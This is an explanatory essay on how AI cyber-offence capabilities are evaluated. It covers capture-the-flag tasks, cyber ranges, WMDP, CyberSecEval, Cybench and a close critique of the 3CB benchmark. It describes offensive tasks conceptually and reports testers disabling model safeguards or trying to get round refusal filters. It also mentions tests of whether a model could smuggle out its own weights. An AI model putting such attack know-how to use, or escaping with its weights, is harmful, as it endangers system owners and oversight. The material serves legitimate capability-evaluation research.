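# Why evaluations of AI cyber capabilities have often lacked transparency and a focus on offensive skills

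## What a cyber evaluation is, and the complaint about it

A cyber evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in computer security, such as finding a weakness in a program, breaking into a machine, or helping a person do either. These evaluations test foundation models, the large general-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, that many applications build on. Their skill at attacking has grown quickly. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

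People disagree about how far outsiders can rely on such results. In October 2024, Anurin and colleagues introduced a set of hacking tests for AI models in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*. They justified the tests by complaining that the assessments developers and governments were already running "often lack transparency and a comprehensive focus on offensive capabilities". To judge that complaint, readers need to know what goes into a test and how people use the result.

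### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a badly written website. She sets up two virtual machines, connected only to each other. One runs a small web shop. The programmer forgot to restrict the shop's product picture page to the picture folder, so the page sends visitors any file they request by name. Elsewhere on the same machine, the tester hides a text file containing a random string, called the flag. The model can get the flag only by reading a file that the shop should never send out. Such exercises are called capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs.

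The second machine is for the model. A language model produces only text, so the tester connects it to a program called a scaffold (some sources call it a harness). The scaffold sends the model its instructions, extracts the proposed command from each reply, runs it in a terminal and returns the output as the next message. The model and its tools together make an agent, which can act over many steps. In a successful run, the agent browses the shop, notices the file names in the picture requests, tries a name that points outside the folder, and continues until it has the flag. The scaffold then checks the flag and ends the run. In a failed run, the agent uses up its thirty turns guessing passwords at the login page.

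Models rarely act the same way twice, so the tester resets both machines and repeats the test ten times. If the agent finds the flag in six runs, she can report a solve rate of 60%, or she can report that the model solved the challenge because it did so at least once. Anurin and colleagues follow the second convention because, they reason, a well-resourced attacker could probably get more out of the model than they did. AISI reported averages over several runs for its CTFs. Both conventions are defensible, but readers need to know which one a figure follows.

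The tester must also decide how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well, which evaluators call elicitation. A clearer instruction, a better tool or more turns might raise the number of successes from six to nine. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* argues that for important decisions such as regulation, only the best-performing setup should count, because the question is what the model can do in principle. Elicitation also has to deal with refusals, since a tester whose model declines to attack the shop learns about its safety training but very little about its skill.

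From six successes in ten attempts, she can conclude that this model, with this scaffold and thirty turns, can usually find and exploit one simple flaw on an undefended server when told to. The result doesn't show whether it could rob a real shop. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI developers support, gives some general reasons for caution in its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It notes that CTF instructions give the agent a definite objective, while a real attacker faces ambiguity. A model may also have seen published solutions during training, a problem known as contamination. If the web shop came from an old competition with solutions online, the model might have succeeded in some of those six attempts by recalling a solution.

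Real evaluations have the same parts on a larger scale. AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated network of several machines where an agent can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take humans an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. The model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

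By December AISI had reported on a harder range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the target was an administrator's password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) instead of a flag.

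The results come with caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody responded to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Reports also differ on the running time. Help Net Security gives 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, while The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, perhaps for the model's fastest run.

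### Attack, defence and the skills that serve both

The web shop is an offensive task because the model must carry out a step of an attack. In a defensive task, the model must protect a system, for example by patching a flaw, detecting an intrusion or analysing a threat. *SecRespond* (2026) is a defensive benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models). The agent examines a disk snapshot from a system that an attacker has compromised and writes an incident report covering detection and repair. Because there is no flag to check, another language model grades the report against a list of checkpoints.

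Many skills are dual-use, meaning they serve both attackers and defenders. Finding a flaw is the clearest example. An agent that reads the shop's code and notices the missing check on file names has done work that the owner would pay for and a thief needs. As the Frontier Model Forum puts it, the ability that lets an attacker exploit a weakness also lets a defender patch it first. Attack and defense differ only after the agent has found the flaw, when it either writes the code to fix it or sends a request that exploits it.

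*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by Irregular, a company that tests frontier models, separates these stages. It defines vulnerability research as finding weaknesses, and vulnerability exploitation as writing working attack code, which may have to get past the target's built-in protections. A test that ends when the model finds the flaw could therefore count as either offensive or defensive, while a test that requires the model to capture the flag is offensive.

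When a developer reports only that it ran CTFs, readers can't tell how much attacking the model did, because definitions of the term vary. *PACEbench* (2025) describes CTFs as tasks in which the agent must exploit a specific vulnerability to retrieve a flag, which makes them offensive by definition. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term more broadly, for exercises that may include cryptographic puzzles or responses to simulated attacks.

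Even a plainly offensive test may cover very little of what attackers do. Irregular divides the field into reconnaissance, writing malware and tools, using existing tools, staying hidden, and gaining entry, whether through software flaws or by deceiving people. The web shop test covers entry and a little reconnaissance. An agent that succeeds ten times out of ten might be very bad at avoiding detection, and the score would not show it.

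### Who runs the tests, and what rests on them

Developers test their own models, often before and after adding safeguards and again close to release. They publish part of the results in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and risks. Governments also test models. AISI, founded in 2023, gets access to some models before launch, according to The Jakarta Post. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House has finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities.

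Contractors such as Irregular supply expertise, and the security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the Zero Energy range. Academics and independent researchers mostly contribute benchmarks. A 2026 survey, *LLM agents security duality*, lists 3CB among the offensive benchmarks and puts those that mix offence and defence under a separate heading.

The most formal use of the results concerns capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy demands stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* names six member firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and each has published a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The wording differs a good deal:

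| Developer | A cyber threshold in its policy, in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | The model gives a moderately skilled person material help in discovering new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Meta | The model automates the whole compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice |
| OpenAI ("High") | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |

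The Frontier Model Forum sees two concerns behind most of these policies. A model might significantly help people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, or it might carry out a whole attack alone. No single score can establish either, so the Forum recommends combining several evaluations with other evidence, though it concedes that it remains unclear which combination is enough. Developers must also judge for themselves what counts as "significant" or "meaningful". Six flags out of ten would be a small part of that evidence. I would not give it more weight without knowing the rest, and an outside reader who sees only the verdict can't either.

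The launch of Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on such a verdict. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI set out to collect all the public evidence it could to find out who was right.

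Test results also reach people who don't run model evaluations. After Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Help Net Security reported that the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

### The two charges and the support for them

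The 2024 complaint is about both transparency (readers cannot see enough of an assessment to judge it) and coverage (the tests do not span the skills that attacking requires). Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a developer could publish every prompt and log from a multiple-choice test, or keep secret a test that covers an intrusion from beginning to end. In the complaint's wording, "often" allows for exceptions, and "comprehensive" implies that some testing of offence was going on.

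*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* makes both criticisms in its abstract and presents its new benchmark as the response in the next sentence. Researchers introducing a benchmark have a reason to find fault with existing ones, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to look at their evidence.

They offer some evidence on coverage. Their review of earlier work reports a "paucity" of studies specifically about the offensive abilities of language models and names three exceptions. It describes two of these, WMDP and CyberSecEval, as multiple-choice benchmarks. That description looks too narrow for CyberSecEval, since its developers at Meta say that the first two versions also covered automatic exploit generation and insecure code. The review also discusses several projects that placed models in interactive environments, including an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which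 GPT-4 hacked 73% of a set of sandboxed websites.

Anurin and colleagues' narrower claim, that the field lacked a "memorization-safe and principled evaluation" of general offensive ability, holds up better. "Memorization-safe" means that the tasks are new, so a model cannot have learned the solutions in training. They responded by creating 15 original challenges based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

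The main text has almost nothing on transparency. It cites publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but only as signs that models are becoming proficient at cyber operations. It does not record what published reports omit or count the assessments that fell short. The closest it comes is a remark that researchers have no agreed way to measure language models' capabilities robustly. That is a real difficulty, but it would remain even if developers disclosed everything about their tests.

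At least one developer was claiming the opposite at the time. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (August 2024), Meta promised a "transparent description" of the cyber tests behind its Llama 3 models and released all the parts that did not depend on manual work. It also added tests of automated social engineering, scaling up manual attacks and autonomous operations. One such release does not refute a complaint about what has often happened, but the complaint still needs evidence beyond the word of those making it. Checking it requires reading what developers and institutes actually published, to judge transparency, and listing what their tests made the models do, to judge coverage.

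## Why early tests asked for little actual attacking

In 2023 and 2024, a model could take most public cyber tests without attacking anything. It chose from four answers, sorted a vulnerability into a category, completed a piece of code, or replied to a request for help with a crime. Capture-the-flag suites did require attacks, but the models of the time rarely solved anything harder than the easier professional tasks.

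### Knowledge questions

The cyber part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) comes closer to attacking than most knowledge tests. Its four-option multiple-choice questions, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), follow an attacker from scouting a target to keeping control of it. The early version had 2,225 questions, of which about two thirds concerned finding weaknesses and preparing attack code, and only 21 concerned scouting. The current version has 1,987, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold dangerous knowledge.

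One question about an attack on Apple's Safari browser requires the model to know how to blank out one small block of a JavaScript object's memory without deleting the whole object. This is one operation in the middle of a long attack. The attacker must also find a flaw in Safari that gives access to the memory, write code that gets past the browser's protections, and persuade a victim to open the page. Because the question is multiple choice, the model only has to recognize the right answer, and a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time. GPT-4 scored 51.8% on the cyber questions.

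Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The test therefore shows very little about whether a high-scoring model could help an attacker.

Other question sets had less to do with attacking. SecEval has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions in nine areas, such as web and application security, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026). For *CyberMetric* (2024), researchers had GPT-3.5 generate up to 10,000 questions from standards, books and papers, and experts spent more than 200 hours checking them.

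*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) found that leading models now approach or reach a perfect score on the general questions in the 80-question version of CyberMetric. That test is saturated, meaning it no longer tells the best models apart. On questions about configuring the products of one security vendor, Fortinet, no model scored above 62.4%. Those questions are hard because the details are obscure, and a perfect score on either set of questions wouldn't be evidence of hacking skill.

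### Threat analysis, secure code and willing helpers

CTIBench tests models on the work of a threat-intelligence analyst, who studies attacks and weaknesses so that an organisation knows what to protect first. Suryanto and colleagues list four tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, matching known vulnerabilities to general classes of weakness, predicting severity scores, and naming the group behind an attack.

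The badly written web shop from the previous section would make a good item for the matching task. The model would read that the shop's picture page returns any file a visitor names, and would be marked correct for answering "path traversal", the standard name for this weakness. Because the description already states the flaw, the model wouldn't have to find it or send the shop any requests.

Meta's CyberSecEval series is harder to classify because it mixes several kinds of test. One measures whether a coding assistant suggests insecure code. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, the models failed 31% of the autocomplete cases. A model that fails puts a weakness into its user's program, which is different from finding and using a weakness in somebody else's, as an attacker must.

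Another test measures compliance. The tester asks a model for help with an attack, and a second language model judges the reply. If the tester requests a program to lock up a company's files and the model returns forty lines of code, this shows that the model is willing to help. But a judge that only reads the reply can't determine whether the code would run, get onto the company's machines or escape its antivirus software.

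The results of the third edition's offensive tests say a good deal about the state of the art in mid-2024:

- **Phishing.** Models tried to talk a victim into compromising their own security, for example by installing malware. Another language model played the victim, which made the test cheap and repeatable but may not reflect how people behave. On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90 and Meta's Llama 3 405B 2.62.
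- **Help for human hackers.** Novices and experts attempted hacking challenges with Llama 3 405B as an assistant. They did not complete significantly more than they had with search engines alone, though results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects.
- **Exploit writing.** Models attacked toy-sized programs with known types of flaw. Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23%, which Meta called incremental progress.
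- **Autonomous attack.** Llama 3 405B tried to carry out the phases of a ransomware attack on a Windows virtual machine. It failed to exploit the target effectively or to keep its access.

The last result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a Cambridge master's thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) objects that Meta used a single custom scenario and a scaffold (the software around the model) that could not run commands interactively. Attackers adjust to what the target sends back, so if the scaffold prevents that, failure may reflect the scaffold as much as the model. Meta itself listed the lack of extra tools, fine-tuning and more elaborate agent designs among the test's limitations.

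### Capture the flag, and Cybench in particular

InterCode-CTF took its tasks from high-school competitions and NYU CTF Bench from university ones. The tasks vary in how much attacking they involve. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed the test setups in 19 papers on hacking with language models. They classed only 19 of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench as web penetration tests, which involve breaking into a website. The suite also includes traditional puzzles in cryptography, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). If a task is to decode a message in a weak cipher, the model can recover the flag by doing algebra, without attacking another system.

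*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) moved up to professional level, with 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It rates each task by its first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The rating doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of difficulty, but it does reflect the fastest team in the field, which numbered 4,493 teams in the competition that supplied 17 of the tasks.

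A CTF can require an agent to find flaws in a system and then exploit them. In one task, a website requires a password and then a one-time code, and the agent receives a copy of the site's source code. One file reveals the username and password (both are "admin"). Another contains the check on the one-time code, which compares values so loosely that the site accepts the logical value "true" instead of the correct digits. The agent must exploit both mistakes on the live server because the copy contains only a dummy flag.

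The organisers have still done part of the attacker's job by choosing the target, providing the source code and guaranteeing that a way in exists. Success on this task shows that the model can exploit a flaw in a small program whose code it can read, which is much more than any of the question sets can show.

Zhang and colleagues ran eight models in the same scaffold. They also split each task into subtasks, a series of short questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the login details. The results were:

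| Model | Tasks solved without help | Tasks solved with subtask questions | Average share of subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
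| Llama 3 70B Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

The best model solved seven of the 40 tasks, or 17.5%. Without help, models succeeded in most attempts at the quicker tasks, but none solved a task that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken humans 136 times as long.

Subtask questions raised this limit only once, when GPT-4o solved a task with a first solve time of 52 minutes. They can also make an agent look more capable than it is. In a guided run on the website task, GPT-4o failed to name the file that contained the faulty check, but still captured the flag after the next question named the file.

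Refusals don't explain the low scores. The team told the models that they were security experts assessing a system, and only Claude 3 Opus refused, five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's top result may reflect contamination, because it was the only model whose training data might have included published solutions to the tasks it solved.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives more recent Cybench scores, which range from 17% to 27% for a group of models that includes Code World Model, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. It counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, which is generous. The report presents these rates as evidence of the limits of frontier models, but none of those three models is among today's strongest, and AISI's results place Mythos Preview well above them. The scores show that Cybench is still hard for some models in use and can still distinguish between them,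 but they don't show how well the strongest models do.

### Explanations for the thin coverage

Benchmark authors sometimes explain their own choices, but any explanation of why the field as a whole tested so little attacking has to go beyond what they wrote.

Researchers have given ease of scoring as a reason for using multiple choice. Li and colleagues chose it because they wanted an automatic measure that other researchers could easily work with, and Keppler and colleagues credit the format with "measurability and scalability". But a program can score a CTF automatically too, since it only has to compare two strings. Good multiple-choice questions aren't cheap to write, either. The early version of WMDP cost more than $200,000 for 4,157 questions across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, or roughly $50 each. Ease of scoring therefore explains why researchers would prefer multiple choice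 to essays, but not why they would prefer it to hacking tasks.

The effort needed to build targets is a bigger reason. Zhang and colleagues report that many existing challenges cannot be built or solved as they stand, partly because they may involve many files and servers. The team added a working solution to each of its 40 tasks and set up automatic checks that the servers were running. Happe and Cito found a median of 15 tasks per test setup, while the knowledge tests have thousands of questions. They also note that popular online training platforms don't publish the instructions for building their challenges, so researchers can't recreate them locally.

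These difficulties with attack environments are documented. The makers of question sets plausibly avoided such environments because of them, but this is an inference. Cost seems to have limited the size and realism of offensive tests more than it prevented them from being built, since researchers could adapt tasks from past competitions.

The models may also have been too weak to be worth testing on long attacks. Zhang and colleagues say they introduced subtasks because many of their tasks were beyond the agents of 2024. Heckel writes that earlier downloadable models could not follow the instructions and output formats needed to carry out an attack. A test that every model fails can't rank them, so benchmark builders would naturally choose an easier one, though this is again an inference.

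The weakness of early models is a better reason to leave hard attacks out of a leaderboard than out of a safety assessment. A safety assessment is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a score of zero on a hard attack is useful, and so is the first score above zero. Zhang and colleagues kept the hardest tasks in their benchmark and said they wanted it to stay relevant for years. Models of the time could also carry out some attacks, since GPT-4 had hacked most of the websites in Fang and colleagues' experiment.

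Many builders of early tests had aims other than measuring attack skills. Four of the eight risks in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* concern the developers and users of AI applications, who want to know whether a coding assistant will give them unsafe code or whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack their chatbot. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) used CTIBench and several question sets to evaluate an assistant for security staff. Such an assistant's work depends largely on knowing the field's concepts and terminology. Both papers state these aims openly, and it is a small inference that the builders had little reason to test attacks.

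WMDP fits this explanation less well because it deliberately favoured offensive knowledge. It was meant to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models, a process called unlearning, and removing defensive knowledge would have hurt legitimate users. A quiz is a sensible way to check whether knowledge has gone, so WMDP asked questions about offensive subjects without asking models to carry out attacks.

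The last possible reason is fear of misuse, which Li and colleagues state outright. A collection of truly sensitive information would help attackers, so they wrote questions about neighbouring or preliminary knowledge and dropped any that experts flagged. However, they report that most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, and only those questions went through an extra round of cross-checking.

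In cybersecurity, the same fear of misuse affected what researchers published more clearly than what they tested. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts and test sets, citing ethical concerns. Zhang and colleagues, however, released their code and full details of their runs because they had found no significant risk and expected the release to help security more than harm it. Fear of misuse therefore seems to explain the shortage of offensive tests less well than the cost of environments or the builders' other aims.

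### Offensive tests before the complaint

Researchers were already testing whether AI models could carry out attacks by October 2024. Eleven of the 19 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed had appeared by then, the first in July 2023. In that paper, GPT-3.5 issued commands to a vulnerable Linux machine and tried to gain higher privileges on it. In later ones, models attacked websites, exploited vulnerabilities that were already public, and practised what intruders do after breaking into Windows and Linux machines. The review leaves out CyberSecEval on the grounds that it tests the security of the models themselves. That seems too strict, since the third edition includes phishing and ransomware tests, and the real number of early offensive tests is higher.

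Most of these were research experiments, while the complaint was about the assessments that developers and governments were running. Those assessments also included attacks. Zhang and colleagues mention that AISI and OpenAI were using CTFs, with tasks graded from high-school to professional level. Li and colleagues wrote that developers were privately investigating whether a model could hack well enough to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could not readily run these tests. Some of the offensive testing that seemed to be missing was therefore being done but not disclosed.

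The complaint is much easier to defend because it includes the word "comprehensive". All eleven early papers tested models on a single machine at a time, and the two network studies in the review date from 2025. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a CTF typically demonstrates one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion may chain several vulnerabilities. Researchers could run hundreds of such tasks without learning whether a model can get from the first machine it compromises to the one that holds the valuable data.

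It doesn't follow that defence had received the attention that offence lacked. Weerawardhena and colleagues sorted the contents of common security benchmarks by topic. They found that application security was heavily over-represented, while security operations, which includes the daily work of watching for intrusions and responding to them, was under-represented. (On cloud security, their text and the caption to their chart contradict each other.)

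They also note that most existing benchmarks test recall through multiple-choice questions or set narrow tasks such as classification. This applies to defensive subjects as much as offensive ones. A model could get full marks for knowing the recommended response to a break-in without ever having to find the intruder in a day's worth of server logs.

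## A benchmark built to cover offensive skills: 3CB

To cover offensive skills systematically, Anurin and colleagues used the MITRE catalogue. They considered several catalogues that security professionals already use and judged this one the most widely adopted and comprehensive. It separates an attacker's aims (tactics) from the means of achieving them (techniques). Lateral Movement, for example, is the tactic of moving from one compromised machine to the next, and one technique for it is taking over a connection that somebody else has left open. The catalogue divides many techniques further into sub-techniques.

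*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* used only the part of the catalogue's April 2024 version that covers ordinary company and cloud systems, leaving out phones and industrial machinery. That part had 14 tactics, 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. The team planned to write at least one new challenge for every tactic.

### How a challenge works

A cybersecurity expert first rated the techniques by how much they matter to catastrophic attacks and how hard they would be to simulate. Some need only a single machine, others need a simulated network, and the hardest need simulated people and would probably raise legal problems. The team used these ratings to decide what to build and wrote 15 challenges.

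Each challenge has a single configuration file that defines it, including the instructions to the agent and the maximum number of turns. The target consists of one or more containers, which are isolated software environments that behave like small computers. The scaffold resets them between runs.

The agent works through a simulated text terminal. It can page through long output or interrupt a program that has hung, as a person at a keyboard would. Heckel objected to Meta's ransomware test partly because it lacked this kind of interaction.

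The agent proves success with a flag, which isn't always stored in a file. In the challenge on exfiltration, or smuggling data out, the flag is a fingerprint computed from the contents of a large file, so the agent has to download the file over a slow connection to calculate it. In the defacement challenge, a hidden service returns the flag once the agent has changed a website as instructed.

Two of the challenges show how much attacking the benchmark involves. In "binpwn", the agent receives a small program that asks for a password. The builders have removed the labels that would make its code easier to follow. The agent also gets a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and looking inside it. In a published log, GPT-4o listed the program's functions, paused it at the start and read its instructions. It then looked up a memory address that appeared in them and found the flag there in readable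 form. The run took six commands. This is reverse engineering, but of a tiny program with very little protection.

In "spearphish", the target is known to open every link it receives by email. The agent has to get the target to visit a link leading back to the agent's own machine, then read the flag from the incoming request. The challenge therefore tests whether the agent can handle the networking, not whether it can persuade somebody to click, which is the difficult part of real phishing.

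### How much of the catalogue 15 challenges cover

Anurin and colleagues claim to cover all 14 tactics, but the table of challenges in their paper names only 13. Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion appear twice, and Resource Development is missing.

The paper's table appears to mislabel "sign", a challenge about signing a program with a home-made key, as Defense Evasion. In the results, the team gives it the catalogue number T1587, which MITRE lists under Resource Development. The task's name also includes that tactic in the version of 3CB in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests built on the UK government's Inspect software.

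A similar correction applies to binpwn. The paper's table puts it under Privilege Escalation, but the results give it the number T1552. According to a copy of the 3CB website, the "bashhist" challenge belongs to the same technique, and the paper lists bashhist under Credential Access. With both labels corrected, the challenges do span all 14 tactics:

| Tactic | What the agent must do | Public? |
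|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scan a machine for open services and find a weak one | Yes |
| Resource Development | Create a signing key and sign a program with it | Yes |
| Initial Access | Get a target who opens every link to visit the agent's machine | Yes |
| Execution | Find a vulnerable service and run commands through it ("rce") | No |
| Persistence | Add its own key to those that a machine accepts for login | Yes |
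| Privilege Escalation | Gain administrator rights through a program that grants them for a password | Yes |
| Defense Evasion | Write a program that behaves differently when someone inspects it | Yes |
| Credential Access | Extract a secret from a program ("binpwn") | Yes |
| Credential Access | Find a password in a long record of past commands ("bashhist") | No |
| Discovery | List a machine's users, including a deleted one | Yes |
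| Lateral Movement | Take over an open connection to reach another machine ("sshhijack") | No |
| Collection | Observe a running program that leaks the flag only to the operating system | Yes |
| Command and Control | Send instructions hidden in network traffic ("nodecontrol") | No |
| Exfiltration | Download a large file over a slow connection | Yes |
| Impact | Deface a website | Yes |

Coverage by technique is much lower. The 15 challenges cover 14 techniques, because binpwn and bashhist share one. That is about 7% of the 202 techniques, or about 2% of the 637 techniques and sub-techniques combined.

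Neither percentage accurately measures what is missing. The total of 637 includes techniques and their parts as separate entries, along with activities that can't sensibly be tested in a container, such as renting a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). But the 7% overstates coverage in one respect, because a technique counts as covered after one small example.

Counting entries also gives them all the same weight. MITRE puts all exploit development, including the search for flaws to exploit, into one sub-technique of Resource Development. Registering a web domain and opening an email account are each separate sub-techniques. 3CB's only Resource Development challenge is the one about signing a program, so a model could get full marks on the benchmark without finding an unknown flaw in real software.

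The catalogue has also changed. It had 216 techniques by October 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) raised that to 222, with 475 sub-techniques, and split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, bringing the number of tactics to 15. 3CB's one challenge in that area is about hiding what a program does, which fits Stealth. Defense Impairment presumably has no challenge, so the unchanged benchmark no longer covers every tactic. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) adds techniques that involve AI. A claim of coverage should therefore specify the catalogue's version, as Anurin and colleagues did.

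### What the models could do in 2024

The team says it tested 14 models, although the paper names 15, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o1-preview. The team tried 80 configurations across the models, varying the instructions and the message format, and ran each model on each challenge at least ten times per configuration. For each model on each challenge, it kept the configuration that worked best.

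The number of runs for each of these pairs ranged from 10 to 228, with a median of 20. Because one success in any configuration was enough to qualify, pairs with more runs had more chances of a lucky success. GPT-4o qualified on rce with a single success in all the team's trials.

The main figures are averages of solve rates over attempts, using the best configuration for each challenge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 75%, GPT-4o 73%, Llama 3.1 405B 69% and Qwen 2 72B 47%. The smaller models failed most of the challenges.

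An appendix to the paper conflicts with these figures. It lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the top performer with an average of 59%, which is impossible if GPT-4o averaged 73% on the same measure. The 59% may come from earlier runs or include weaker configurations, but the paper doesn't explain it.

The scores look alarming next to those from Cybench, where the same top three models each solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks. Some of the gap must come from keeping the best configuration, but most of it probably comes from 3CB's challenges being easier. According to the guidelines in the 3CB code repository, GPT-4 should be able to complete a challenge in about 20 steps, and contributors should not over-engineer one: "as long as it models some cyber capability and the model succeeds, it's fine".

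If testers choose tasks that current models can solve, those models will score well. The guidelines are for people adding new challenges and may not describe how the team made the original 15, but the results are consistent with the team having followed them. Scores of around 70% are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the models of 2024 were. They are more useful for comparing models and for showing which small steps a model could already manage alone.

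Llama 3.1 405B's score is interesting because Llama 3 405B had failed Meta's ransomware test. The scaffolds differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, both results would make sense if the model could perform many steps of an attack separately but not combine them.

### Does one challenge stand for a whole tactic?

Anurin and colleagues describe their challenges as a sample from the space of cyber skills. One challenge can represent a tactic only if success on it predicts success on other challenges of the same kind, and their results give reason to doubt that it does.

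The best evidence comes from binpwn and bashhist, since they share both a tactic and a technique. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was highly reliable on binpwn. Only GPT-4o ever solved bashhist, which had an overall solve rate of 3%. The team had expected bashhist to be very easy, because the administrator's password appears in plain text among the old commands. They guessed that the surrounding commands distracted the models.

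If the benchmark had contained only binpwn, Sonnet would have looked strong at obtaining credentials, and if it had contained only bashhist, Sonnet would have looked very weak. This is the only pair of challenges in 3CB that allows the comparison, and it doesn't establish how well the challenges for other tactics represent those tactics.

The ranking of models also changed from challenge to challenge. Sonnet solved the debugger challenge in every run, while GPT-4o solved it in 43% of runs, but GPT-4o solved the rce challenge and Sonnet did not.

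### Message formats and safety filters

Some of the variation had nothing to do with hacking. A scaffold needs a convention for telling the model's commands apart from its reasoning, and the team compared three: XML tags, Markdown code blocks and JSON, a format for structured data. To estimate the effect, they fitted a regression of this form:

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · format + *b*₂ · model + *b*₃ · (format × model) + *u* + *e*

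Here *y* is 1 if a run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The *b*₃ term lets a format help one model more than another, *u* accounts for differences in difficulty between challenges, and *e* is the remaining random variation.

GPT-4o's solve rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in the main results. Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 were much less sensitive to the format, and Anurin and colleagues saw no straightforward reason why it affected some models and not others.

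OpenAI's o1 models did poorly for a different reason. Their safety filters stopped them from attempting many of the tasks, and the team counted refusals as failures. A full pass through the benchmark cost about $500, and the team didn't have the budget to find prompts that reliably got round the filters. As the paper acknowledges, readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the o1 models' skill from their scores. Refusals seem to have had little effect on the other models' scores. When the team read the logs, it found that models that apologised were usually doing so for having failed a task rather than refusing it.

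### Judging 3CB by its own complaint

3CB does well on transparency. The team published the scaffold, 11 of the challenges and a website where anyone can browse the runs. The paper gives the catalogue version, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. Without these details, readers would struggle to work out the coverage, spot the mislabelled tactics or notice that Sonnet has two different averages. Publication also lets other people maintain the tests. In May 2026, the maintainers of the Inspect version fixed an error in how it applied the turn limits so that it matched the original again.

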